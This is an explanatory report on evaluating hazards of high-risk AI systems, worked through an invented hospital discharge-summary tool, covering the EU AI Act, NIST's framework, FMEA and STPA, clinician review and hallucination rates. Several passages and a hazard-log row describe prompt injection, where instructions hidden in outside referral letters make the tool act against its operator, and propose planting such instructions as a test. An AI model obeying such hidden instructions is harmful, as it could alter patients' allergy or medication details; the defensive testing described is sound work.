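# Evaluating the hazards of high-risk AI systems before making public claims about their accuracy and safety

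## High-risk AI systems, hazards and public disclosure

A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Hospitals use such systems to summarise patient records, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and banks use them to help decide who gets a loan. Some laws define the term more narrowly, by listing specific uses. The organisations that build or deploy these systems often make public claims about their accuracy and safety on product pages, in tenders and in system cards (a developer's published reports on a model's or system's tests, limits and safeguards). Authorities have begun to police these claims. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement over such claims with Pieces Technologies, which sells clinical summarisation software.

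Three kinds of failure matter most here. A system can hallucinate, which means it presents output as supported by the source material or the facts when it is not. It can leak personal data, either from its training text or from the records it handles. It can also have a security weakness that an attacker exploits to make it act against its operator's wishes. An organisation that has looked for these failures and measured them has some substantiation, meaning evidence for a claim at the time it makes the claim. If it has not looked, it is guessing, even if the guess later turns out to be right.

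### One wrong allergy

Suppose a hospital group runs a tool that reads patient records and drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened during a hospital stay and which medicines to continue. A vendor built the tool on a general-purpose language model. The tool drafts 200,000 summaries a year, about 550 a day, and a clinician signs each one. The tool and all the figures about it are invented.

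One patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. The draft states that the patient has no known drug allergies, and the clinician signs it. Two weeks later the family doctor prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient goes into anaphylactic shock.

The shock is the harm, and the hazard is the condition of the system that can lead to it, namely that a summary can state a drug allergy wrongly. This hazard is present even when nobody gets hurt, and it would have been present even if the family doctor had remembered the allergy. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) takes the same definition of risk from the EU's AI Act, but uses "risk source" where other standards use "hazard".

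A mitigation is a change to the system, its use or its supervision that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, the vendor might add a software check that compares the allergy line of every draft with the allergy list in the record and blocks any draft that does not match. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. Here it would include the risk to patients whose allergy appears only in a nurse's free-text note, which the check does not cover.

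Some arithmetic shows why these terms should be kept separate. If one draft in 1,000 misstates an allergy, the tool produces 200 such drafts a year. If the software check blocks 90% of them, 20 remain, and if clinicians catch half of those, 10 wrong letters leave the hospital. How many of the 10 lead to shock depends on how often someone then prescribes the drug. The error rate measures only how often drafts are wrong, so a vendor that publishes it as "the risk" leaves out the checks and prescribing decisions that affect how many patients are harmed.

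*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how two international standards define "risk". ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000, losing a contract also counts as a risk, so a company could truthfully report that it "manages its AI risks" while mostly protecting its revenue. Ziosi and colleagues follow the safety standard and do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation. A contract clause that makes the hospital liable for allergy errors, for example, transfers the vendor's risk without protecting patients.

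The clinician's signature is also a mitigation, and probably the first one the vendor would mention in its brochure. But Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a protective measure can fall short of its purpose and can itself create risk. After finding 29 drafts correct, a clinician may read the thirtieth less closely, and a doctor who sees the signature may assume that someone checked the draft. The signature therefore needs testing like any other part of the system.

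### Why the use matters more than the model

If a language model invents a drug when a novelist asks for a poison and a dose, little harm is done, but the same error in a patient's discharge summary could kill someone. The model and its rate of hallucination may be identical in both cases.

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, base their method on the idea that a model's risks depend on how it is used. Part of their explanation is that developers used to train one model for one problem, such as whether to approve a loan, so governing the model also meant governing its use. This is no longer true of foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. A low rate of false summaries may be tolerable when someone summarises a film review for private use, but serious when the document is a legal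 contract. General benchmarks don't capture this difference because they mostly test models without regard to any particular use.

The method splits a system into six parts that can each carry risk: the broad domain (such as hiring), the specific use, the context, the data, the model and the prompt (the instructions and other input the model receives). Context covers who works with the system and where its output goes. For example, an analysis of job interviews creates additional risks once it leaves the company that commissioned it. Similarly, the discharge tool's letters go to doctors who never saw the draft or the full record.

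Piorkowski and colleagues note that some risks stay with a model across uses, and that an organisation can save money by reusing earlier findings about them. For example, if the training data contains copyrighted text, that text may surface in any use. How much each finding matters then depends on the use. Their framework is an initial design, illustrated on one use and a small subset of risks, so the case for it rests more on argument than on results.

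One of their examples also looks too generous. They suggest that attacks through the prompt matter less when an organisation deploys a model internally, under controls on its use. The discharge tool is internal, yet it reads referral letters and other documents from outside the hospital. Any of these could contain a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction that makes the system act against the wishes of its user or operator. An evaluator would therefore have to check where the tool's inputs come from as well as who operates it.

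A vendor can truthfully report a model's score on a general benchmark, but that score does not substantiate a public claim about the model's performance on discharge summaries, because nobody tested the model on them.

### From the use to the public statement

If the use decides which hazards matter, an evaluation has to start there. For the hospital tool it would run as follows.

1. Define the use. The hospital and the vendor write down which wards the tool serves, which records it reads, who relies on the letters and what the tool must not do. They also set the level of risk they will accept. It is better to do this before any results arrive, because a threshold chosen afterwards tends to sit conveniently close to the score.
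2. Find the hazards. Each one goes into a hazard log, the record of every hazard with its causes, severity, mitigation, supporting test and residual risk.
3. Test them. The evaluators measure how often drafts misstate an allergy, whether the tool reveals another patient's data, and whether a planted instruction changes a letter.
4. Mitigate, beginning with the hazards that carry the most risk.
5. Retest, and not only the part that changed. An instruction to leave out doubtful statements may reduce hallucinations and increase omissions, which are pieces of information that the output should have contained and left out.
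6. Decide on release, by comparing the residual risk with the level set at the start. Whoever decides needs the authority to refuse.
7. State the result, together with the version tested, the test conditions and the residual risk.

Much of the work of evaluating an AI system's hazards is ordinary safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues describe five stages in the established standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has adopted a framework for its examiners with a similar starting point. It begins with a system's defined purpose and permitted use, then classifies its risk (OCC, 2026).

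Deciding whether to release a system is the hardest step to reduce to a procedure. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that judging whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that under the AI Act neither the safety team nor its managers should settle the moral part alone. Engineers in older fields can look up a threshold in an approved standard, but general-purpose AI has no such thresholds yet. A statement that a tool "met our safety criteria" is therefore hard to assess unless the company also publishes the criteria.

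Evaluators also have to return to an earlier step when the tool's language model is replaced or the tool is used in a new ward with different patients. Figures published before the change no longer describe the system as it is now used.

### The high-risk class in EU law

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this sequence legally required. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the Act's four tiers: prohibited uses, tightly regulated high-risk uses, uses that carry transparency duties, and all other uses, which are largely unregulated.

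A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, one of which is having a use listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, the list includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A provider (roughly, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market) may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is listed. It must then document that assessment before launch, and national authorities can request it.

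The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through product safety law. It qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU legislation in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are one example. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Systems used only for user assistance, efficiency, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

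The discharge tool's vendor might sell it as a way to save clinicians' time, but that label would not settle whether the tool is high-risk, because an allergy error endangers health. To qualify, the tool would still have to be a regulated product or part of one, which depends largely on whether medical device law covers it. It could plausibly fall outside the legal class while its errors remain just as dangerous. A reader could therefore easily mistake "not high-risk under the AI Act", which describes the tool's legal classification, for a claim that the tool is safe.

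Article 9 requires a risk management process for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out four steps. First, the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the discharge tool, such misuse would surely include signing a draft unread. Third, it evaluates further risks that emerge from data gathered after launch, such as complaints from family doctors. Fourth, it adopts measures that target the risks it has identified. The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate.

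Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems to find suitable measures, and to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce the risk further or abandon the system. Separate articles cover what providers must disclose about accuracy and limits.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the European Union postponed them because the supporting technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law.

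A high-risk system placed on the market before the Act's duties start to apply to it must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A vendor that launched the discharge tool in 2027 could therefore run it for years without an Article 9 process, even if the tool were high-risk. If the vendor replaced the underlying language model, it would have to decide each time whether the change was significant. Until the duties apply, a claim to "comply with the AI Act's high-risk requirements" can only describe voluntary preparation.

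### The NIST framework

The main American counterpart, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, is entirely voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. The framework has four functions. An organisation addresses its culture and responsibilities under Govern, establishes the context and describes the risks under Map, analyses those risks under Measure, and sets priorities and acts on them under Manage. The last three functions correspond loosely to the steps of Article 9. However, the framework has no list of high-risk uses, and an organisation can apply it to any AI system.

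NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular setting or technology. It released its generative AI profile on 26 July 2024. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks. Three of them, confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), data privacy and information security, are the kinds of failure that matter most for the discharge tool. The other nine range from harmful bias to environmental impact, and a hospital would still have to work out which of them apply to its letters.

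Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates from 26 January 2023. On the framework's main web page, NIST announces that it is revising this version but gives no completion date. The page also links to a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a further profile, on critical infrastructure.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so anyone looking for these documents now will find some unfamiliar terms. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's former AI topic page under a new title, and it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework by its old name. The OCC's examiners' framework uses "SI" throughout to mean AI.

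A company that has used the framework may say so, and should name the version. Readers can learn from this statement how the company organised its work, but not how often the discharge tool gets an allergy wrong.

### Who reads the disclosure

Readers of a public statement face different decisions, so a figure that helps one reader may be useless to another.

| Audience | What they decide | What they need |
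|---|---|---|
| Buyers, such as a hospital | Whether to buy the tool, and with which safeguards | Results on records like their own, the version tested, known limits, the work that each mitigation demands of staff |
| Users, such as the signing clinician | What to check in this draft, and when to discard it | The errors that occur most often or do most damage, and where in a letter they tend to appear |
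| Affected people, such as patients | Whether to object, ask questions or request a correction | That AI drafted the letter, what happens to their data, whom to contact about a mistake |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate, permit or stop the use | The hazard log, the test methods and full results, incidents since launch |
| The public | Whether to trust the organisation and support such uses | A plain account of the main hazards and residual risk, and who did the testing |

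A clinician checking a single letter needs to know whether the allergy line or the follow-up appointment is more likely to be wrong. An overall accuracy figure, such as 98%, does little to help with that, though it might help a buyer compare two products.

Some of these readers will be legally able to obtain more information than the public. Under the amended Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. The European Union also strengthened the position of companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose. The original provider must give them technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing where relevant. This duty does not apply if the original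 provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot despite such a term could not use this provision to learn about the chatbot's known failures, and would have to look for them itself.

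## Analysing hazards on paper before testing

A hospital that has to look for a tool's failures itself can start before testing. It needs a description of the system and a few people who know how the work is really done. The hazards they write down largely determine what the tests will cover, because people don't design tests for hazards they haven't thought of.

Ideally, analysts would calculate the risk. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula, R = Σ fᵢcᵢ. An analyst lists every adverse event, multiplies its yearly frequency (f) by the harm it does each time (c), and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier argue that this is impractical for most systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events, hardly any data exist on their frequency, and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Engineers in older fields have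 also lacked such data, and AI developers have borrowed two of their methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

In an FMEA, a team takes a system apart and writes down how each part could go wrong. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps. For the invented discharge tool they would look like this:

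1. List the functions. The tool retrieves the record, drafts the allergy line, drafts the medication list and so on, until the hospital sends the signed letter.
2. List the failure modes, meaning the ways in which each function can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Note the existing controls and score detection. This scale runs backwards, so that 10 means hardly anyone would notice the failure.
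6. Multiply the three scores. The product, between 1 and 1,000, is the risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

The second step depends most on imagination, and a few prompts help. In a later case study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sorted failures by whether a function stops working, works only partly, does too much or does something unintended. For the allergy line, these failures could mean that the line is missing, that it mentions penicillin but leaves out latex, that it adds an allergy the patient doesn't have, or that it picks up the mother's allergy from the family history.

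### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

Suppose the team gives a misstated allergy a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 6, which multiply to 162. Printing the ward's old phone number on letters is a nuisance (severity 3), but it happens often (8) and clinicians rarely check the number (8), so it scores 192 and the team would fix it first.

Real analyses produce similar results. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. Treating the wrong patient had the maximum severity of 10 but scored only 2 on each of the other scales, so its risk priority number was 40. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which enlarges the treated area, had a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 400.

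The scores are ranks, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that multiplying ranks has no clear meaning, because a rank of 4 is higher than a rank of 2 but not twice as much. For the discharge tool, the order of priority depended on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the team had labelled the top two levels of severity 12 and 15 instead of 9 and 10, the levels would be in the same order, but the misstated allergy would score 12 × 3 × 6 = 216, more than the phone number.

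Shebl and colleagues list further oddities, drawing on earlier engineering work. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some, such as 60 and 72, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection gets 192, as does one scored 8, 3 and 8. If the severity score of each goes up by one point, the first product rises by 64 and the second by only 24, although the second failure is far more serious.

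People also disagree about the scores. When members of Gilmore and Rowbottom's team scored 34 failure modes separately, half had scores more than five points apart on at least one scale. The team settled these differences in a meeting, but agreeing on a score doesn't make it more accurate.

Gilmore and Rowbottom tried subtracting 1 from each score so that it fits in one digit, then putting the digits side by side instead of multiplying the scores. The wrong-patient hazard gets 911 and the needless-coaching hazard gets 479. This keeps the most severe failures at the top, but a very rare failure now outranks a common one that is only slightly less severe. For a short log, it is probably better to skip the single number and let people argue about the hazards themselves.

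### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could allow them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind it, which is that most accidents in complex systems with a lot of software begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps. Analysts begin with losses, which are events that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For the discharge tool, these include a patient being injured or dying and private information reaching a stranger. They then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a letter that misstates an allergy.

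Analysts also turn each hazard into a constraint, which is roughly its opposite. In an example from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the hazard is that safeguards do not match a model's capabilities. One constraint is that they must match at all times, and another sets out what the system must do if they stop matching. The hospital could likewise require that no letter goes out with an allergy line that contradicts the record, and that the system holds any letter in which the two differ.

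Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, by which actions, and what information comes back. The vendor controls the model by choosing its version and instructions. The software check controls the draft by blocking or releasing it, and the clinician controls the letter by editing, signing or discarding it. The diagram alone can reveal a gap. For example, a family doctor who spots a wrong allergy will probably phone the ward, but the ward may have no routine way of telling the vendor.

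In the third step, the analysts identify unsafe control actions by considering whether each control action would be dangerous if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. For example, the check might not run when a clinician asks for a new draft, or the vendor might switch to a new model before the hospital has retested the tool.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the tool drafts a letter at two o'clock and the check finds that it agrees with the record. At three, a nurse adds a penicillin allergy that the patient has just mentioned. At four, the clinician signs. The model copied the record correctly and the check compared the right fields, but the letter no longer matches the record. An FMEA team could easily miss this because no part failed. The remedy is to run the check again at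 signing, since a more accurate model would not prevent the error.

### A hazard log for the discharge tool

Hazards found by either method are recorded in the same hazard log. Here are four of its rows. A real hospital would have to set the severities with its own clinicians.

| Hazard | Cause | Severity | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented allergy: the letter states an allergy, or the lack of one, that the record does not support | The model fills in a line that letters usually contain, or repeats an error from an earlier note | Life-threatening if it hides a real allergy; moderate if it rules out the best antibiotic | Software copies the line from the record's allergy list, and the model cannot edit it | Compare the line with the whole record, including free-text notes, for patients whose allergies are known |
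| Omitted drug | The drug appears only in a scanned chart or deep in a long record | Life-threatening for drugs such as insulin | Software lists every current prescription, and the clinician marks each as continued or stopped | Delete known drugs from correct drafts and count how many deletions the software and the clinicians catch |
| Another patient's data in a summary | The tool retrieves the wrong record or keeps text from an earlier session | Serious breach of privacy; life-threatening if a doctor acts on the data | The tool can open one patient's record at a time and starts a new session for each letter | Put unique phrases in test patients' records and search for them in other patients' letters |
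| Hidden instruction in a referral letter | The model cannot reliably tell an instruction from text it should summarise | Up to life-threatening, depending on what the instruction changes | Text from outside cannot alter the allergy or medication lines, and the tool cannot send anything | Plant instructions in test referrals and count the letters that change |

The log's remaining column, residual risk, stays empty until someone has run the tests.

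An FMEA would probably find the allergy and the omitted drug, since both are drafting failures. The referral letter is easier to find with STPA, because its control structure diagram shows that a stranger's text reaches the same model that receives the vendor's instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the rows on allergies and drugs belong near the top. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a companion audit of three commercial tools for writing clinical notes, missing or wrong information about allergies and medication was the largest group of verified failures.

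One easily overlooked cause is that the record itself may contain notes that an AI wrote. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers planted unsupported possible diagnoses in patient records and had language models summarise the records. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and found that the planted diagnosis had passed into the summary in 10, each time still worded as a possibility. The AI content was synthetic and the records predate such tools, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how common it is in hospitals.

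### Stronger and weaker mitigations

Hong and colleagues consider controls that prevent a hazard, make it less likely, stop it from causing a loss, or limit the loss. A similar order works for the hospital, with the strongest mitigation first:

1. Remove the hazard. If software copies the allergy line, the model can no longer invent one.
2. Constrain the system. A tool that can open only one record at a time has much less opportunity to mix up patients.
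3. Detect errors. A software check or a clinician looks for mistakes after the model has made them.
4. Warn users. A banner reminds the clinician that an AI wrote the draft and may be wrong.

Mitigations further down the list rely more on someone noticing a problem every time. A clinician who sees the same banner on every draft will soon stop reading it.

The strongest option is not always available, and it can create a new hazard. A copied allergy line, like the software check, still misses an allergy recorded only in a nurse's note. The hospital could remove hidden instructions completely only by stopping the tool from reading outside documents, which may contain the history that the family doctor needs. The realistic choice is to limit what the tool can do with text from those documents.

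Detection also works better for added or altered content than for omissions. Vendors often use a second language model as a judge to check the note against its source and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one error, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

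Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the judge to flag. Detection improved when they had the model list the facts from the consultation and check each one against the note. But their more sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This is a good reason to give the clinician a list of prescriptions to tick off instead of relying on a general search for omissions.

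### Why clinician review is weaker than it looks

The clinician's signature counts as detection. How much it detects is uncertain, but several experiments give cause for concern.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians had said they found the drafts safe. They edited some of the other erroneous drafts, but not necessarily to correct the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

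Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a usable product would, so these figures do not carry over directly to discharge letters.

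Other evidence is more reassuring, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many errors its clinicians would miss. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) found that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests, but edits show only the errors that people caught. A randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not, which counts against their simply having copied it. However, the trial did not plant any errors in the chatbot's output.

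*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the reader and the machine do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. In the earlier example, 20 wrong drafts a year got past the software check and clinicians caught half of them. If the hospital had measured that 50% on ordinary errors, it might not hold for these 20, because they concern allergies that appear only in free-text notes, where a busy clinician may not look either. If clinicians caught only 2 of the 20, 18 wrong letters would leave the hospital each year instead of 10.

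The hospital should therefore test the signature with planted errors, including some that the software check is known to miss.

### Trials of the methods on AI systems

Much of the research on using FMEA and STPA for AI is about whether people find them workable. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the practitioner for ten minutes.

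The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. Some noticed that STPA has a systematic way of considering how people interact with a system, while FMEA does not. They also doubted that either method would fit companies that reward teams for launching products. One product manager thought the methods would require "an entirely new type of person". Others wondered how to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use, which is less of a problem for a hospital using one tool for one kind of letter. These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and the interviews left too little time to try the loss scenarios properly.

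In a 2023 case study, Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator for artists at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters, and using the finished product. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators. They found 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages with FMEA, and 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions with STPA. Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

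The findings partly overlapped. Both methods identified that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA identified a problem between teams, in which the safety team delivers the filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

The counts do not show that the methods find equally many hazards, because the same person led both analyses, used the same material, and limited each to selected steps or control actions. Rismani and colleagues compared the results with published concerns about image generators. They had no list of later failures to use for comparison, and they acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of events that have not happened.

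MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has tried STPA on a system closer to the discharge tool. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) analysed a language model that looks up documents and answers from them. They found that starting from scratch was slow and difficult even for experts, so they wrote six general hazard scenarios for others to adapt. Each scenario includes tests for different levels of access to the system and questions for setting priorities.

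Of the scenarios for their fictional business analyst, only undetected poor output rated high on both technical risk and impact. Their tests for it range from benchmarks of the model to trials with real users. A buyer who cannot inspect the internals of the vendor's model could still run the user trials.

Ready-made scenarios have gaps too. In MITRE's list, the malicious person is a user who types a query. None of the six scenarios covers an attacker who hides an instruction in a document that the system looks up, so a hospital that copied the list would leave the referral letter out of its log. MITRE did not measure how many hazards the six scenarios miss.

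### Language models as hazard analysts

Because the work is slow, several groups have used language models for some of it. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars. The researchers merged these into 50 with the model's help, then designed controls for three. They found the long list useful for identifying hazards they had not expected, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas, but did not test how accurate or complete it was.

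Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems-based method without human guidance, with poor results. Both models failed to apply systems thinking and did not follow up on their own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step builds on the one before. Newer models may well do better.

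The most informative comparison comes from radiotherapy. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examines software that plans radiation treatment automatically and had already been through two FMEAs by experts. Team members used four language models to look for more failure modes. The models proposed 190, and the team discarded 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

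The models rated these 79 as much riskier than the experts did, with an average risk priority number of 110 compared with 36. The experts put only three above the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-rated one, staff skip a manual check because they believe the software has already done it.

This is evidence that expert lists are incomplete, but it has limits. An earlier team had already listed a very similar failure, although Nair and colleagues argue that the cause was different. No comparison group of experts looked again without the models, so part of the gain may come from the second look. Because Nair and colleagues removed every failure that the earlier studies had listed, the results do not show how many known hazards the models would have missed.

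A tool that drafts safety analyses can itself fail in ways that affect safety, and Tetteh and colleagues give as examples citing standards that do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test and failing to record which model wrote what. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. They also ran STPA on the tool itself. With strong models, the analysis covered 18 of their 21 principles for sound analysis and all 8 for running the tool. With weaker models, it covered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. They measured coverage by searching the text for matching phrases, so the figures reflect how well the analysis covered their own principles, not how many real accidents it would have foreseen.

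### How many hazards an analysis misses

None of these studies measured what share of an AI system's real hazards an analysis misses. Two hospital studies of FMEA come closer, because they compared the FMEA results with incidents that staff had reported.

Shebl and colleagues had two teams analyse the use of two antibiotics in an English hospital trust. Of 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem. A consultant who reviewed the work noticed that the teams had left out allergy checks. At the cancer centre, Gilmore and Rowbottom found that 13 of 38 incidents matched none of their failure modes, though nine of these were delays or scheduling problems.

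Both studies are small, and staff do not report every incident, so the true share of missed hazards could be higher or lower. Still, the discharge tool's vendor would be unwise to assume that its log is complete, and could keep adding to it. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024) describes a hospital team that linked its incident reports to its FMEA and found 16 further failure modes in a little over 15 months.

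The vendor can truthfully say that it carried out an FMEA or STPA, and can state which version of the tool the analysis covered, who took part, which hazards they found and which tests they plan. It cannot claim that it has identified every hazard, or that a long hazard log shows the tool is safe.

Analysis on paper also cannot turn the scores into error rates. Shebl's teams estimated that most of the failures they identified would happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly estimated about once a year. The discharge tool's analysts are also guessing when they give a misstated allergy an occurrence score of 3, and only a count of errors in actual drafts can show whether that guess is accurate.

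## Measuring hallucination in controlled tests

Two evaluators can read the same drafts and honestly report very different error rates if they define errors differently or divide the errors by different totals. They need to agree on the definition and the total before anyone reads the drafts.

### Unsupported, false and missing statements

Hallucination covers both false statements and unsupported ones, which need different checks. Suppose a nurse mishears a patient and records a penicillin allergy that he doesn't have. If a model repeats the allergy in his discharge letter, the statement agrees with its source but is false. If the model also writes that he smokes, which is true but not in his records, it had no grounds for the statement and may guess wrong about the next patient.

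An evaluator can check support by comparing the letter with the record, but checking truth requires information from outside the record, for instance from asking the patient. Tests of summarising tools therefore mostly measure support, and a good result doesn't show how many errors the record itself contains. A chatbot that answers from memory has no source document to compare with, so evaluators can only check truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation.

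Evaluators need to search for omissions separately, because checking each sentence of a letter won't reveal that it leaves out the patient's insulin. They have to start from the patient's record and decide what the letter should include.

Researchers define hallucination differently. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts advice that contradicts current clinical guidelines as hallucination, even if the model invented nothing about the patient. Under a narrower definition, the same advice would count as a wrong judgement, and the hallucination rate would be lower.

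### A check of 450 clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest manual check of clinical notes written by language models. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each. GPT-4, now an old model, wrote most of the notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors.

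Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript. They marked every sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The last two rows below are calculated from the published totals.

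| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note denies a clinically relevant fact, such as by recording no drug allergies for a patient who has one. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or stated a cause that nobody had mentioned.

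A larger share of hallucinations than of omissions were major, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is right for any single error, but omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A vendor that worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the serious errors in place.

### Sentence, letter or patient

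The 1.47% is a rate per sentence, and the same system's rate could be much higher per note or per patient. The average note had 29 sentences, so if hallucinations fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share cannot exceed 42%, and it would be lower than 35% if the errors clustered in a few notes. If hallucinations fell at random, a patient who receives three such notes in a year would have about a 72% chance of at least one hallucination.

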